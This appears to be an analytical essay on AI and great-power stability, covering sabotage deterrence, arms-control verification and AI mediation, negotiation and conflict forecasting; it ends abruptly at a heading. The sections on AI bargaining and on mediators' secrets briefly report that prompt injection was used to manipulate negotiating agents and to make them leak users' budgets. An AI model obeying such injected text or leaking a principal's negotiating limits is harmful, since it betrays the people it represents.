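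The usual calculation behind preventive war does not hold between nuclear powers. If a war cost Arland five times the territory's income in each period, attacking now would be worth 3 × (0.7 − 5), or −12.9, and Arland would do better to give up the territory. An attack makes sense only if Arland expects waiting to lead to something worse, such as conquest, or believes a small attack would be enough.

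Fearon, in an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will lead to an outcome this bad. He argues that a state with a well-designed arsenal could still retaliate, so even a rival with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade it. Leaders who believe this can accept losing the race. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter even when those beliefs are wrong.

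### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a more orderly way to act on this urge to attack. Each great power would threaten to disable any project to build superintelligence for one country alone, first by covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Governments would discuss in advance what would provoke them, begin with mild measures, and accept inspections. In the example, Arland would stop Belmark from growing stronger, so nobody would need to trust Belmark's promises about how it would use its strength.

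MAIM threatens to attack a rival that has not yet attacked, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks this misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail. Under MAIM, he argues, both sides would be permanently ready to carry one out. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, rely on fragile supply chains, and use laboratories that well-resourced spies can already enter.

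A threat also works only if defying it leaves the target worse off than complying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try. This is a serious objection to threats of mild sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the country to spend money on protection and push it towards less alarming research methods. That would slow a race but might not end it.

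Enforcement also depends on knowing when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such proposals assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as the main warning sign, and expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They add, fairly, that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a policy of attacking on poor intelligence makes each error more damaging.

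Supporters and critics also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that look like a bid for dominance, because sabotage has to remain possible. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend them, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the situation could become dangerously unstable if the two approaches met, because only missiles would still threaten projects that could withstand hackers and saboteurs.

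Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then take effective action against American projects, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The same estimates give a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Many such attacks would be cyberattacks, which might not lead to war, but a 17 percent chance is still alarming for an arrangement meant to keep the peace.

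### Whether faster development would be safer

Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps and at different rates in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. RAND adds that a country that lost the race to advanced AI might later pull ahead if it coped better with the accidents and disruption that followed. All this would slow the shift in power, as in the version of the example where Arland decides to wait.

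Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while each was deeply uncertain about the other. A faster transition to AGI would shorten the dangerous period, provided that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of computing projects. AGI could then help them simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how it might escalate. Rivals could run these simulations on separate machines if they shared some assumptions and formats.

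This could prevent wars that begin with a misunderstanding. It would not help Arland, which already understands its position perfectly. A good simulation would show Arland that its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and that it should attack today. Faster progress would also make that chance fall more steeply. Kreps also acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

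Brundage, by contrast, considers speed itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. The policies of the three leading AI companies let them relax their safeguards if others do. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been closer to Brundage's forecast, which leaves less time to set up the openness on which Kreps's argument depends.

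Governments will probably have a motive for a preventive attack before an AI enforcer exists. A government needs only to believe that its rival is about to get far ahead, while an enforcer would require trustworthy AI, a treaty, and leaders willing to give up weapons. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that one country might gain a decisive lead while others were still working on an enforcer. Fear of a rival's lead could also push governments to negotiate sooner, but they would have to rely on the tools available at the time.

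Some of those tools do not require an enforcer. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer some of the sources of its power to its rival. A state that leads in AI could share models or computing capacity with its rival, or limit its own. If Belmark gave up enough of its advantage that Arland's chance of winning fell only to 0.55 and stayed there, Arland could get 1.9 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. But Arland would first have to be sure that Belmark had given up that much of its advantage.

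## Checking compliance with arms limits by machine

Arland would accept Belmark's promise to limit its power only if Arland could check that Belmark was keeping the promise. Verification of an arms agreement can miss small violations, but it has to detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. It also has to give an honest government a way to clear itself of suspicion. Governments already do much of this work with satellites, and AI could help them do it better. The same software could also help one side find and destroy the other's weapons.

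### What New START's inspectors counted

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two governments checked these numbers with satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so the United States could look for it by satellite. By April 2022 the two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, or nearly six a day since the treaty took effect.

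Ten of the yearly inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. The host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Covers hid the design of its warheads, so the inspectors counted the bumps under the covers. Russian inspectors objected to the rigid covers on American Trident missiles because they feared the covers could conceal extra warheads.

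If Russia had secretly added warheads to 40 of 400 deployed missiles, inspectors who chose ten missiles at random over a year would have had about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the 40. If Russia had cheated on only four missiles, the chance would have been about 10 percent. Mobile missiles were even harder to inspect. After the United States announced an inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that this was often long enough to drive the launchers away.

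Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it also stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own. Without inspections or Russian data, American officials could not confirm that Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). They thought it might have gone slightly over for part of the year, but had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that three yearly reports in a row did not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit.

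Morić and Korda take this as evidence that governments can detect significant violations from a distance. That seems right for new silos and submarines, and a few extra warheads would hardly matter against a limit of 1,550. But in 2024 American officials could still base their estimates on Russian declarations less than two years old. Those estimates will become less accurate as the declarations age, because Russia can add warheads to existing missiles without building anything new.

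### Why openness can be dangerous

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because monitoring that is open enough to reassure the other side can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Iraq, one of their cases, had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the sites that inspectors had visited. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, applies Coe and Vaynman's explanation to AI.

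Suppose Arland will sign a treaty only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of catching Belmark with more missile trucks than the treaty allows. Belmark will sign only if the monitoring adds no more than 5 percentage points to the chance that a first strike would destroy its force.

| Monitoring of Belmark's trucks | Chance of catching a violation | Added chance that a first strike succeeds |
|---|---|---|
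| Satellites, with no help from Belmark | 40% | 0 points |
| Trucks line up at their bases twice a year | 70% | 3 points |
| A live tracking device on every truck | 99% | 60 points |

No row satisfies both governments, so there is no treaty, even though both might prefer one to an arms race. If better software raised the chance of detection in the second row to 85 percent, they could agree. But if it also raised the danger to Belmark from 3 points to 8, they would again be unable to agree. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that research on new technology and verification has focused almost entirely on the gain in transparency.

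Silos are an easier case because the rival already knows where they are. Even so, a country with more silos than missiles may want to keep secret which ones are empty. If it has 300 silos and 100 missiles, an attacker that fires two warheads at each silo needs 600 warheads, but only 200 if inspections reveal which silos are empty. This matters for China, whose new silo fields may be only partly full.

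### Searching from space

Missile silos are hard to hide. Morić and Korda calculate that digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, several teams outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. AI could let analysts repeat such a search over a whole country every week. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) discuss remote monitoring for more difficult targets, such as undeclared uranium mines and secret weapon stores.

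Few published studies measure how well machines can check compliance with arms limits. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find Chinese air defence missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. With its help, analysts finished the search in 42 minutes instead of about 60 hours, with about the same accuracy of 90 percent. But these sites have a distinctive layout, and a warhead store disguised as a warehouse would be much harder to find. Morić and Korda show a program that finds and classifies aircraft at a Russian air base, but give no error rates.

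Software can also detect unusual activity at a known site. A radar satellite measures the ground twice, perhaps a few days apart, and a program looks for places where the measurements differ. This can reveal vehicle tracks that are invisible in a photograph. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses the technique to check on nuclear sites between observations. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around warhead stores with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that any truck leaves a clear trace. A program that had processed months of such images could alert analysts when the pattern of traffic changed.

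Other public evidence could help explain an alert. A program might link a freshly dug site to a construction contract, a company's purchase of heavy cranes and a video posted by a local resident. But the link is only as reliable as the weakest piece of evidence, and a program that searches millions of documents will find some suspicious coincidences by chance.

### A hundred false accusations

Suppose a program screens 10,000 sites, five of which hold hidden illegal missiles. If it detects 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the compliant sites, it will flag four or five real violations and about 100 compliant sites, so only about 4 percent of its alarms will be correct. A government that accused its rival after every alarm would soon lose its credibility.

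Human analysts can remove most of the errors. If they reject 95 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the real violations, about nine sites remain, four of them real violations. Inspectors could visit all nine in a year if the treaty allowed as many inspections as New START did. But New START's inspections covered only declared facilities, so a new agreement would have to let inspectors visit suspicious undeclared sites. Military commanders dislike such visits.

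The program would have to screen the sites repeatedly. If the errors in each search were independent, weekly searches would produce about 5,200 false alarms a year. In practice, many would come from the same odd-looking buildings, which analysts could rule out once they had been explained. A country that was cheating might then hide missiles in a building the analysts had already cleared.

Governments therefore need an agreed way to handle alarms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes one that already exists for civilian nuclear sites, in which international inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspect site. The United States and Russia had a commission for settling disputes under New START, until Russia stopped attending. An agreement could set a deadline for explaining an alarm and allow the accuser to ask for another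 satellite pass with the doors open. Morić and Korda think a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating than the findings of inspection visits, which rarely uncover a direct violation.

### Inspections without visits

Russia now opposes regular inspections on its territory, so Morić and Korda propose that each side show its weapons to the other's satellites. Their plan would keep New START's limits and revive its data exchanges. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. Bombers and missile trucks would carry codes large enough to read from space. At an air base, an AI program would count the bombers in radar images, and a sharper camera would read the codes when the sky cleared.

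Commercial satellite images, which show details down to about 30 centimetres, may be too coarse to show whether an open silo contains a missile. A secret photograph that Trump tweeted in 2019 revealed that American spy satellites could show details of 10 centimetres or less. Loading a large Russian missile into a silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass every six hours would have at least one chance to catch a country trying to load one unseen.

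To let a satellite count warheads, the country being inspected would take the cover off a missile's front section and leave it exposed. Satellite images cannot distinguish a warhead from a dummy, but they can show the maximum number of warheads the missile could be carrying. That is usually enough, because a country gains nothing by filling its quota with dummies.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides observed it until 1986 and checked each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence. Morić and Korda argue that a similar arrangement would cause governments few political difficulties. This seems optimistic about Russia, which stopped sending even routine data in 2023 and under this arrangement would have to open silos on request.

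Warheads in storage are a bigger gap. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover. A treaty on all warheads would also cover many more sites, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that inspections would be expensive for the inspecting country and disruptive for the host. Morić and Korda would start with sites where a government says it has no warheads. Inspectors would visit each site once to confirm this, and satellites would then monitor it for new construction or large deliveries.

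### Proving a fact without revealing the evidence

A country could cheat on a disarmament treaty by dismantling dummies and keeping the real warheads. To rule this out, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in 2014, borrowing the idea of a "zero-knowledge proof" from cryptography.

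One method compares an object presented as a warhead with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine sends neutrons through each, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors with counts beforehand. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 600 at another, the host adds 700 and 400. The inspector then reads about 1,000 at both points and learns nothing about the design. A dummy that let 450 through at the first point would give a reading of about 1,150, far more than random variation would explain.

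The host might try to load one set of detectors to suit the dummy, so the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. The inspector has an even chance of exposing the trick in each round, so the host has only a one in 32 chance of getting through five rounds. A team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the principle in 2016 on small cubes of aluminium and steel. Nobody has used it in a treaty. The two sides would also need a genuine warhead for comparison, which inspectors might get by picking one at random from a deployed missile.

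Cryptography could also keep the positions of weapons secret. Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and Edward Felten proposed in 2019 that a country hand over an encrypted list of its warheads and their locations. The other side cannot read the list but can detect any later changes to it. If a satellite photographs a launcher, the other side can ask the country to unlock the entry for that place and date, and a missing entry would be a violation.

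Forethought suggests using an AI auditor to check compliance with arms limits. Two parties would agree on questions, such as whether Russia has more than 1,550 deployed warheads. The auditor would examine one side's secret files and request anything that seemed to be missing. It would report its answers and how reliable it judged the files to be, and its operators would then delete the data. The proposal is only a sketch, and Forethought considers it technically difficult because the auditor would have to be extremely reliable. The inspected side might also fabricate a complete set of records. One of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit.

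Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. A territory of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres contains a million one-kilometre squares. Someone who could keep asking whether a launcher was in a chosen half of the remaining area would find the right square in 20 questions. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and ask about totals rather than locations.

### Camouflage, forged pictures and rival models

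The main threat to verification is concealment, because a government cheating on a treaty wants inspectors to count too few launchers, whereas in war it would want the enemy to count too many. A government might put a false floor over a missile to make its silo look empty, or paint a truck in a pattern that confuses the other side's software. New START banned interference with satellite monitoring, so a net over a launcher could itself be a violation. Honest governments could make verification easier, for instance by placing radar reflectors in empty silos.

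A government can publish commercial satellite images as evidence without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But image generators can now produce a convincing picture of a missile base that does not exist, and a guilty government can dismiss a real picture as a fake. The best protection is to obtain pictures of the same place from several companies, preferably by both camera and radar. Satellite operators could also digitally sign each image when it is taken, which would expose later changes but would not help if the operator was dishonest.

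Distrust of a rival's AI is less of a problem for checking compliance than for a shared forecaster or an AI enforcer, because the United States and Russia could each run their own program on the same pictures. If the American program identified a launcher and the Russian one a fuel truck, people from both countries could examine the picture and debate details such as the number of axles. If an auditor kept its evidence secret, nobody could check its answer. Pledges about who makes launch decisions are also difficult to check.

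### Software that can count and target

Machine learning already does much of the first sorting of American satellite images, according to Austin Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists. Much American nuclear and conventional targeting is based on those images. Long thinks the software may prevent mistakes such as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A program that can recognize Russian missile trucks to check treaty compliance can also be used to target them.

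A treaty might even improve the targeting software. If Russia displayed its launchers several times a year, American engineers would get a steady supply of labelled pictures to train it on. Morić and Korda propose letting crews remove the markings before going on patrol, but the shape of the truck would stay the same.

Governments could partly solve this problem by releasing location data after a delay, because a count of launchers is still useful a week later, while a position may be out of date within an hour. They would have to limit how much they released, since a year of old positions might reveal where the crews prefer to hide. The problem would also be smaller if AI let a rival find the launchers without a treaty, because a country gives up less by allowing a count of launchers that its rival can already find.

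Vedomosti reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump did not rule out inspections in the United States, Russia and China as part of a deal to reduce arsenals. No negotiations are under way, and the Arms Control Association wants the five oldest nuclear powers to start by freezing the size of their forces. UNIDIR (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes "demonstrative verification", in which a state would prove its own restraint without a treaty, using open data and widely available monitoring tools. The United States could open a few silos to Russian and Chinese satellites now and lose very little, since it is publicly known that its silos hold about 400 missiles. China would take a larger risk by doing the same.

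## What AI has done so far in mediation, negotiation and conflict forecasting

Satellites and software can check a limit on missiles only after governments have agreed on one. Researchers, charities and the UN have begun to use AI at an earlier stage, to help people in a dispute find terms both sides can accept or to warn that fighting is coming. There appears to be no public case of AI easing a dispute between great powers. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers discussing public policy, people role-playing a dispute over a purchase, and civilians in countries at war.

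### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. British adults in small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose one in a simulated election. The members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

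The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as the mediator, after receiving some training, and was promised a bonus for good statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. In further experiments, groups were less divided after using the machine, but not when people only read one another's opinions. The experiments involved a total of 5,734 people, including a sample that matched the British population.

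A 56 to 44 lead over amateurs is modest, and no professional mediator took part. The participants gave nothing up and represented only themselves. DeepMind trained the system to write statements people would endorse, but people can endorse the same vague statement and still disagree about how to act on it.

The simulated election also makes the system harder to use between governments. In a group of five, the election can choose a draft that three or four members like. With only two governments, there is no majority, and either can veto the result. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system gave minority opinions fair weight at first but too much after the round of criticism. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion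 if AI was running it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had each of 164 participants play an online seller whose customer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the angry customer. The two could settle by trading a refund, apologies and the removal of the bad reviews they had written about each other. If either walked away, the participant lost the chance of a bonus.

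| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Openings the mediator used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% | 7% |

The negativity of the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke, but did not change significantly after a human mediator spoke. However, the differences between groups in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the gap between two of them would have to be almost 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

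The AI mediator therefore seems to have calmed people without clearly helping them settle. Even the calming effect is uncertain, because another language model scored the emotions and agreed only moderately with human raters. Also, one of the two parties in every dispute was a chatbot, which, unlike a political leader, had no pride or voters to consider.

### Consultations in Yemen, Libya, Israel and Palestine

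The UN has used AI in real conflicts, mainly to consult civilians. Its usual platform, Remesh, lets a moderator put a question to up to 1,000 people at once. Participants write answers and vote on a sample of other people's. Software then estimates how everyone would have voted on the rest and reports what share of each group agrees with each answer. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), whose first author works for Remesh, counts more than 60 such UN dialogues since 2020.

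The first online mass consultation in support of an active UN mediation took place in Yemen, according to *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (OSESGY, 2020). The UN mission in Libya held another after political talks in Geneva (UNSMIL, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans*, 2021). Konya and his co-authors used the platform with Israeli and Palestinian peace activists during the war in Gaza. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes a project by Kufus's own organization, the Finnish peace foundation CMI, that used a WhatsApp chatbot instead.

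| Consultation | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen, June 2020 | More than 500, mostly from civil society groups | 95% thought fighting the coronavirus required a ceasefire; 85% called new peace talks important and urgent |
| Libya, January 2021 | 1,000 | More than 70% thought the Geneva meeting had gone well |
| Israel and Palestine, April to July 2024 | More than 100 peace activists | Ten joint statements, each with at least 84% support on every side |
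| Yemen, January to March 2025 | 150 young people nominated through political parties | 77% favoured the parties' plan for the country; opinion split almost evenly on three questions |

The Israeli and Palestinian project began with separate dialogues among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. One way the organizers ranked statements was by support in the least favourable group. A statement with 70 percent support on one side and 68 percent on the other therefore ranks above one with 98 and 50 percent, despite its lower average. This rule suits two hostile sides much better than a majority vote, because a large group cannot outvote a small one. GPT-4 then merged the best statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. However, the participants were already committed to peace, and the project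 had no comparison group.

In the 2025 Yemen project, the chatbot asked ten open questions and accepted voice messages, which made up about 60 percent of the answers. Software transcribed and translated the answers and sorted them into 1,742 arguments. Staff had to correct some of the sorting, for instance where the program confused federalism with decentralization. The answers came to roughly 350,000 words, which one person could read in a few days, so AI was convenient but not necessary at this scale. It would be far more useful with 10,000 participants.

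The 77 percent support is unsurprising, since parties that had helped write the plan also nominated the participants. The disagreements are more useful to a mediator. About half thought national reconciliation was essential, while the other half thought it impossible without a political settlement first. They also split over foreign involvement and whether democracy or stability should take priority.

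Results can depend heavily on who takes part. In a later exercise in Libya, UNSMIL found that people at its consultations were keener on dissolving the country's institutions than those who answered its online poll. Respondents to a telephone survey of 1,400 randomly chosen Libyans leaned more towards adopting a constitution first, and 95 percent of them had never heard of the proposals under discussion.

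Agreement among civilians also does not bind those who are fighting. Yemen's warring parties accepted a nationwide truce only in April 2022, almost two years after 95 percent of participants in the UN's consultation had called for a ceasefire. In Libya, another UN-run political dialogue was still presenting recommendations in June 2026, according to UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans*. Leaders of nuclear powers might learn from such a consultation what their citizens would tolerate, but Russia and China would be unlikely to let a foreign platform be used to survey their citizens.

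### Draft treaties for Ukraine

CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes an attempt to apply AI to a war that a nuclear power was fighting. In early 2025, its researchers gave a language model the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles on possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches chosen documents for relevant passages and a model writes its answer from them. This makes the model less likely to invent things. The researchers asked it first what peace agreements have in common, then what each side wanted and what might block a deal. Finally, they asked for three draft agreements:

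- The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no security guarantees and no monitoring.
- The moderate draft added a buffer zone, international monitors and a non-aggression pact. Ukraine would become neutral and recover only some of its land.
- The comprehensive draft had Russia recognize Ukraine's borders and withdraw from the disputed territories, while the two countries signed a mutual defence pact.

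The last idea is absurd for two countries at war. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model's draft kept Ukraine "nonaligned" but free to join NATO later, and CSIS could not see how the two fit together. Even the minimal draft required Russia to withdraw and offered it little in return. The model summarized the subjects of a negotiation reasonably well, but it had no way to determine what either government would accept, and a bargaining range exists only if there are terms both would accept.

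CSIS presents the drafts as an aid to analysts and does not report that any negotiator used them. CSIS has also built an interactive program called Strategic Headwinds, which looks for overlap between the two sides' positions, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). The Pentagon's AI office helps fund the laboratory that made it.

Researchers on the broader MOVE 37 project at Harvard's Belfer Center plan tools to research an issue, track each country's position, try out strategies, and transcribe and translate talks as they happen. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports on a February 2026 session in India where they looked for partners and presented plans and prototypes, but no measured results. Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, said the work is difficult because positions change during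 talks, governments deliberately misrepresent them, and it is unclear what counts as success when many parties are involved.

The most convincing use mentioned there was clerical. Gabriela Ramos, who worked on UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics, recalled that the process involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and said AI could have mapped each country's position. Negotiators of a missile treaty could use the same help without trusting AI to judge what they should concede.

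### AI agents that bargain

Other researchers have let AI do the bargaining. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message to manipulate the other side's model.

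These agents bargained over ordinary deals, where both sides usually gain and either can go elsewhere. The closest test of negotiation among great powers is still the board game Diplomacy, in which players represent the European powers before the First World War. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of it online and scored more than twice the human average. This shows that a program can negotiate persuasively, but it doesn't show that one can make peace, because players win Diplomacy by forming alliances to conquer the others.

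### Forecasting new wars

Programs that forecast conflict can look far more accurate than they are, because most countries at war this year will still be at war next year. Suppose 30 of 190 countries are at war, and each year three of the wars end and three begin elsewhere. A rule that predicts no change would be right about 184 countries, or 97 percent, but would miss all three new wars.

A fairer test covers only the 160 countries at peace. A program that issued warnings for 16 of them and predicted two of the three new wars would be doing very well, but 14 of its 16 warnings would still be false.

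Past violence is the best predictor of future violence, but it is little help in predicting conflict in countries that have been peaceful for years. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) therefore trained a program on the topics covered in more than four million newspaper articles, to detect rising tension before violence began. The news data improved the predictions, though new wars remained much harder to predict than renewed ones.

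A war between great powers would be even harder to forecast, because there are so few examples to learn from. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times, including in the Chinese-Soviet border clashes of 1969 and the crises between India and Pakistan.

Language models can reason about a new situation without a long list of similar past cases, and their forecasts have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions Metaculus posed between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is like giving the correct answer a 61 percent chance when the other side gives it 50 percent, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.13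 percent.

That is impressive progress, but a general forecasting contest can hardly measure skill at forecasting a great-power war. If no war came, two forecasters who had put the chance of one at 0.1 percent and 1 percent would have scores on that question less than a point apart, even though the tenfold difference would matter enormously to a government.

Some companies claim to forecast more accurately than the record supports. One company, CulturePulse, models how people in a conflict will behave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) reports that a founder called the model 95 percent accurate in "managing future outcomes by predicting human behaviour". The UN's development agency gave the company a $113,000 contract to study the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The agency said that the contract ended in December 2023 and that the analysis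 did not progress because of the war.

### Warnings that leaders do not believe

A correct forecast doesn't help prevent a war if leaders reject it. American and British intelligence warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and had other options. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year before the October 2023 attack, but that officials had considered it beyond Hamas's abilities.

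In both cases, officials had the crucial information and explained it away. An AI forecast might have helped if they could have seen how often its earlier warnings were right. But that record would also include false alarms, and preparing for a war is expensive. A leader who had already received several false warnings might reasonably ignore the next one.

### Answers that change with the language

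Two governments that ask the same model the same question in different languages may get different answers. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes that were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. The model was also more likely to deny that an attack had happened when the question was in the attacker's language. Negotiators who consulted it separately could arrive with different numbers, each believing theirs came from a neutral source.

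GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may do better, particularly if they look up their sources. Someone would need to test them in English, Chinese and Russian before the great powers relied on them for a common set of facts.

The available data can also favour one side. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, searches the news for signs that both sides of a conflict are ready for a deal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2024 that Didi's Israeli model was in use but its Palestinian one was not, partly because language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic. Between great powers, uneven data might favour the more secretive side. Andrew Reddie of Berkeley told Michigan Public that America's adversaries have an advantage because "we publish everything". An AI mediator that relied on public documents would probably estimate Washington's negotiating limits more accurately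 than Beijing's.

Models may also treat states differently for no obvious reason. In an earlier CSIS test, eight models tended to give more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In the nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in 2026, models more often advised Russia and China than the United States to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The tests used different models and asked about different kinds of force, so the results do not contradict each other. But they mean a foreign ministry could not measure the bias once and apply the same correction from then on.

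Training on past agreements also biases a model towards solutions that negotiators have already tried. Akord.ai, a chatbot trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, tends to recommend approaches that have failed there and gives shallow answers about why they failed, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Most of the agreements in the CSIS collection come from civil wars, so they may be a poor guide to a dispute over missile defence or Taiwan.

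### Secrets in the mediator's hands

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute could see how much each side valued a refund, an apology and the reviews, which helped it suggest trade-offs. But each suggestion could also reveal something about those priorities. If a mediator proposed that China accept limits on its missiles in return for limits on American interceptors, each government would wonder what the other had told the mediator.

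Commercial agents have already leaked their users' budgets during negotiations, and an opponent can use prompt injection to encourage such leaks. The 2025 Yemen consultation reduced the risk by collecting no names and restricting access to the raw answers, although it still relied on WhatsApp, the messaging company Twilio and a Google database. That may be acceptable for collecting young people's opinions, but no government would send its negotiating limits through so many companies.

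### Why there is no great-power case

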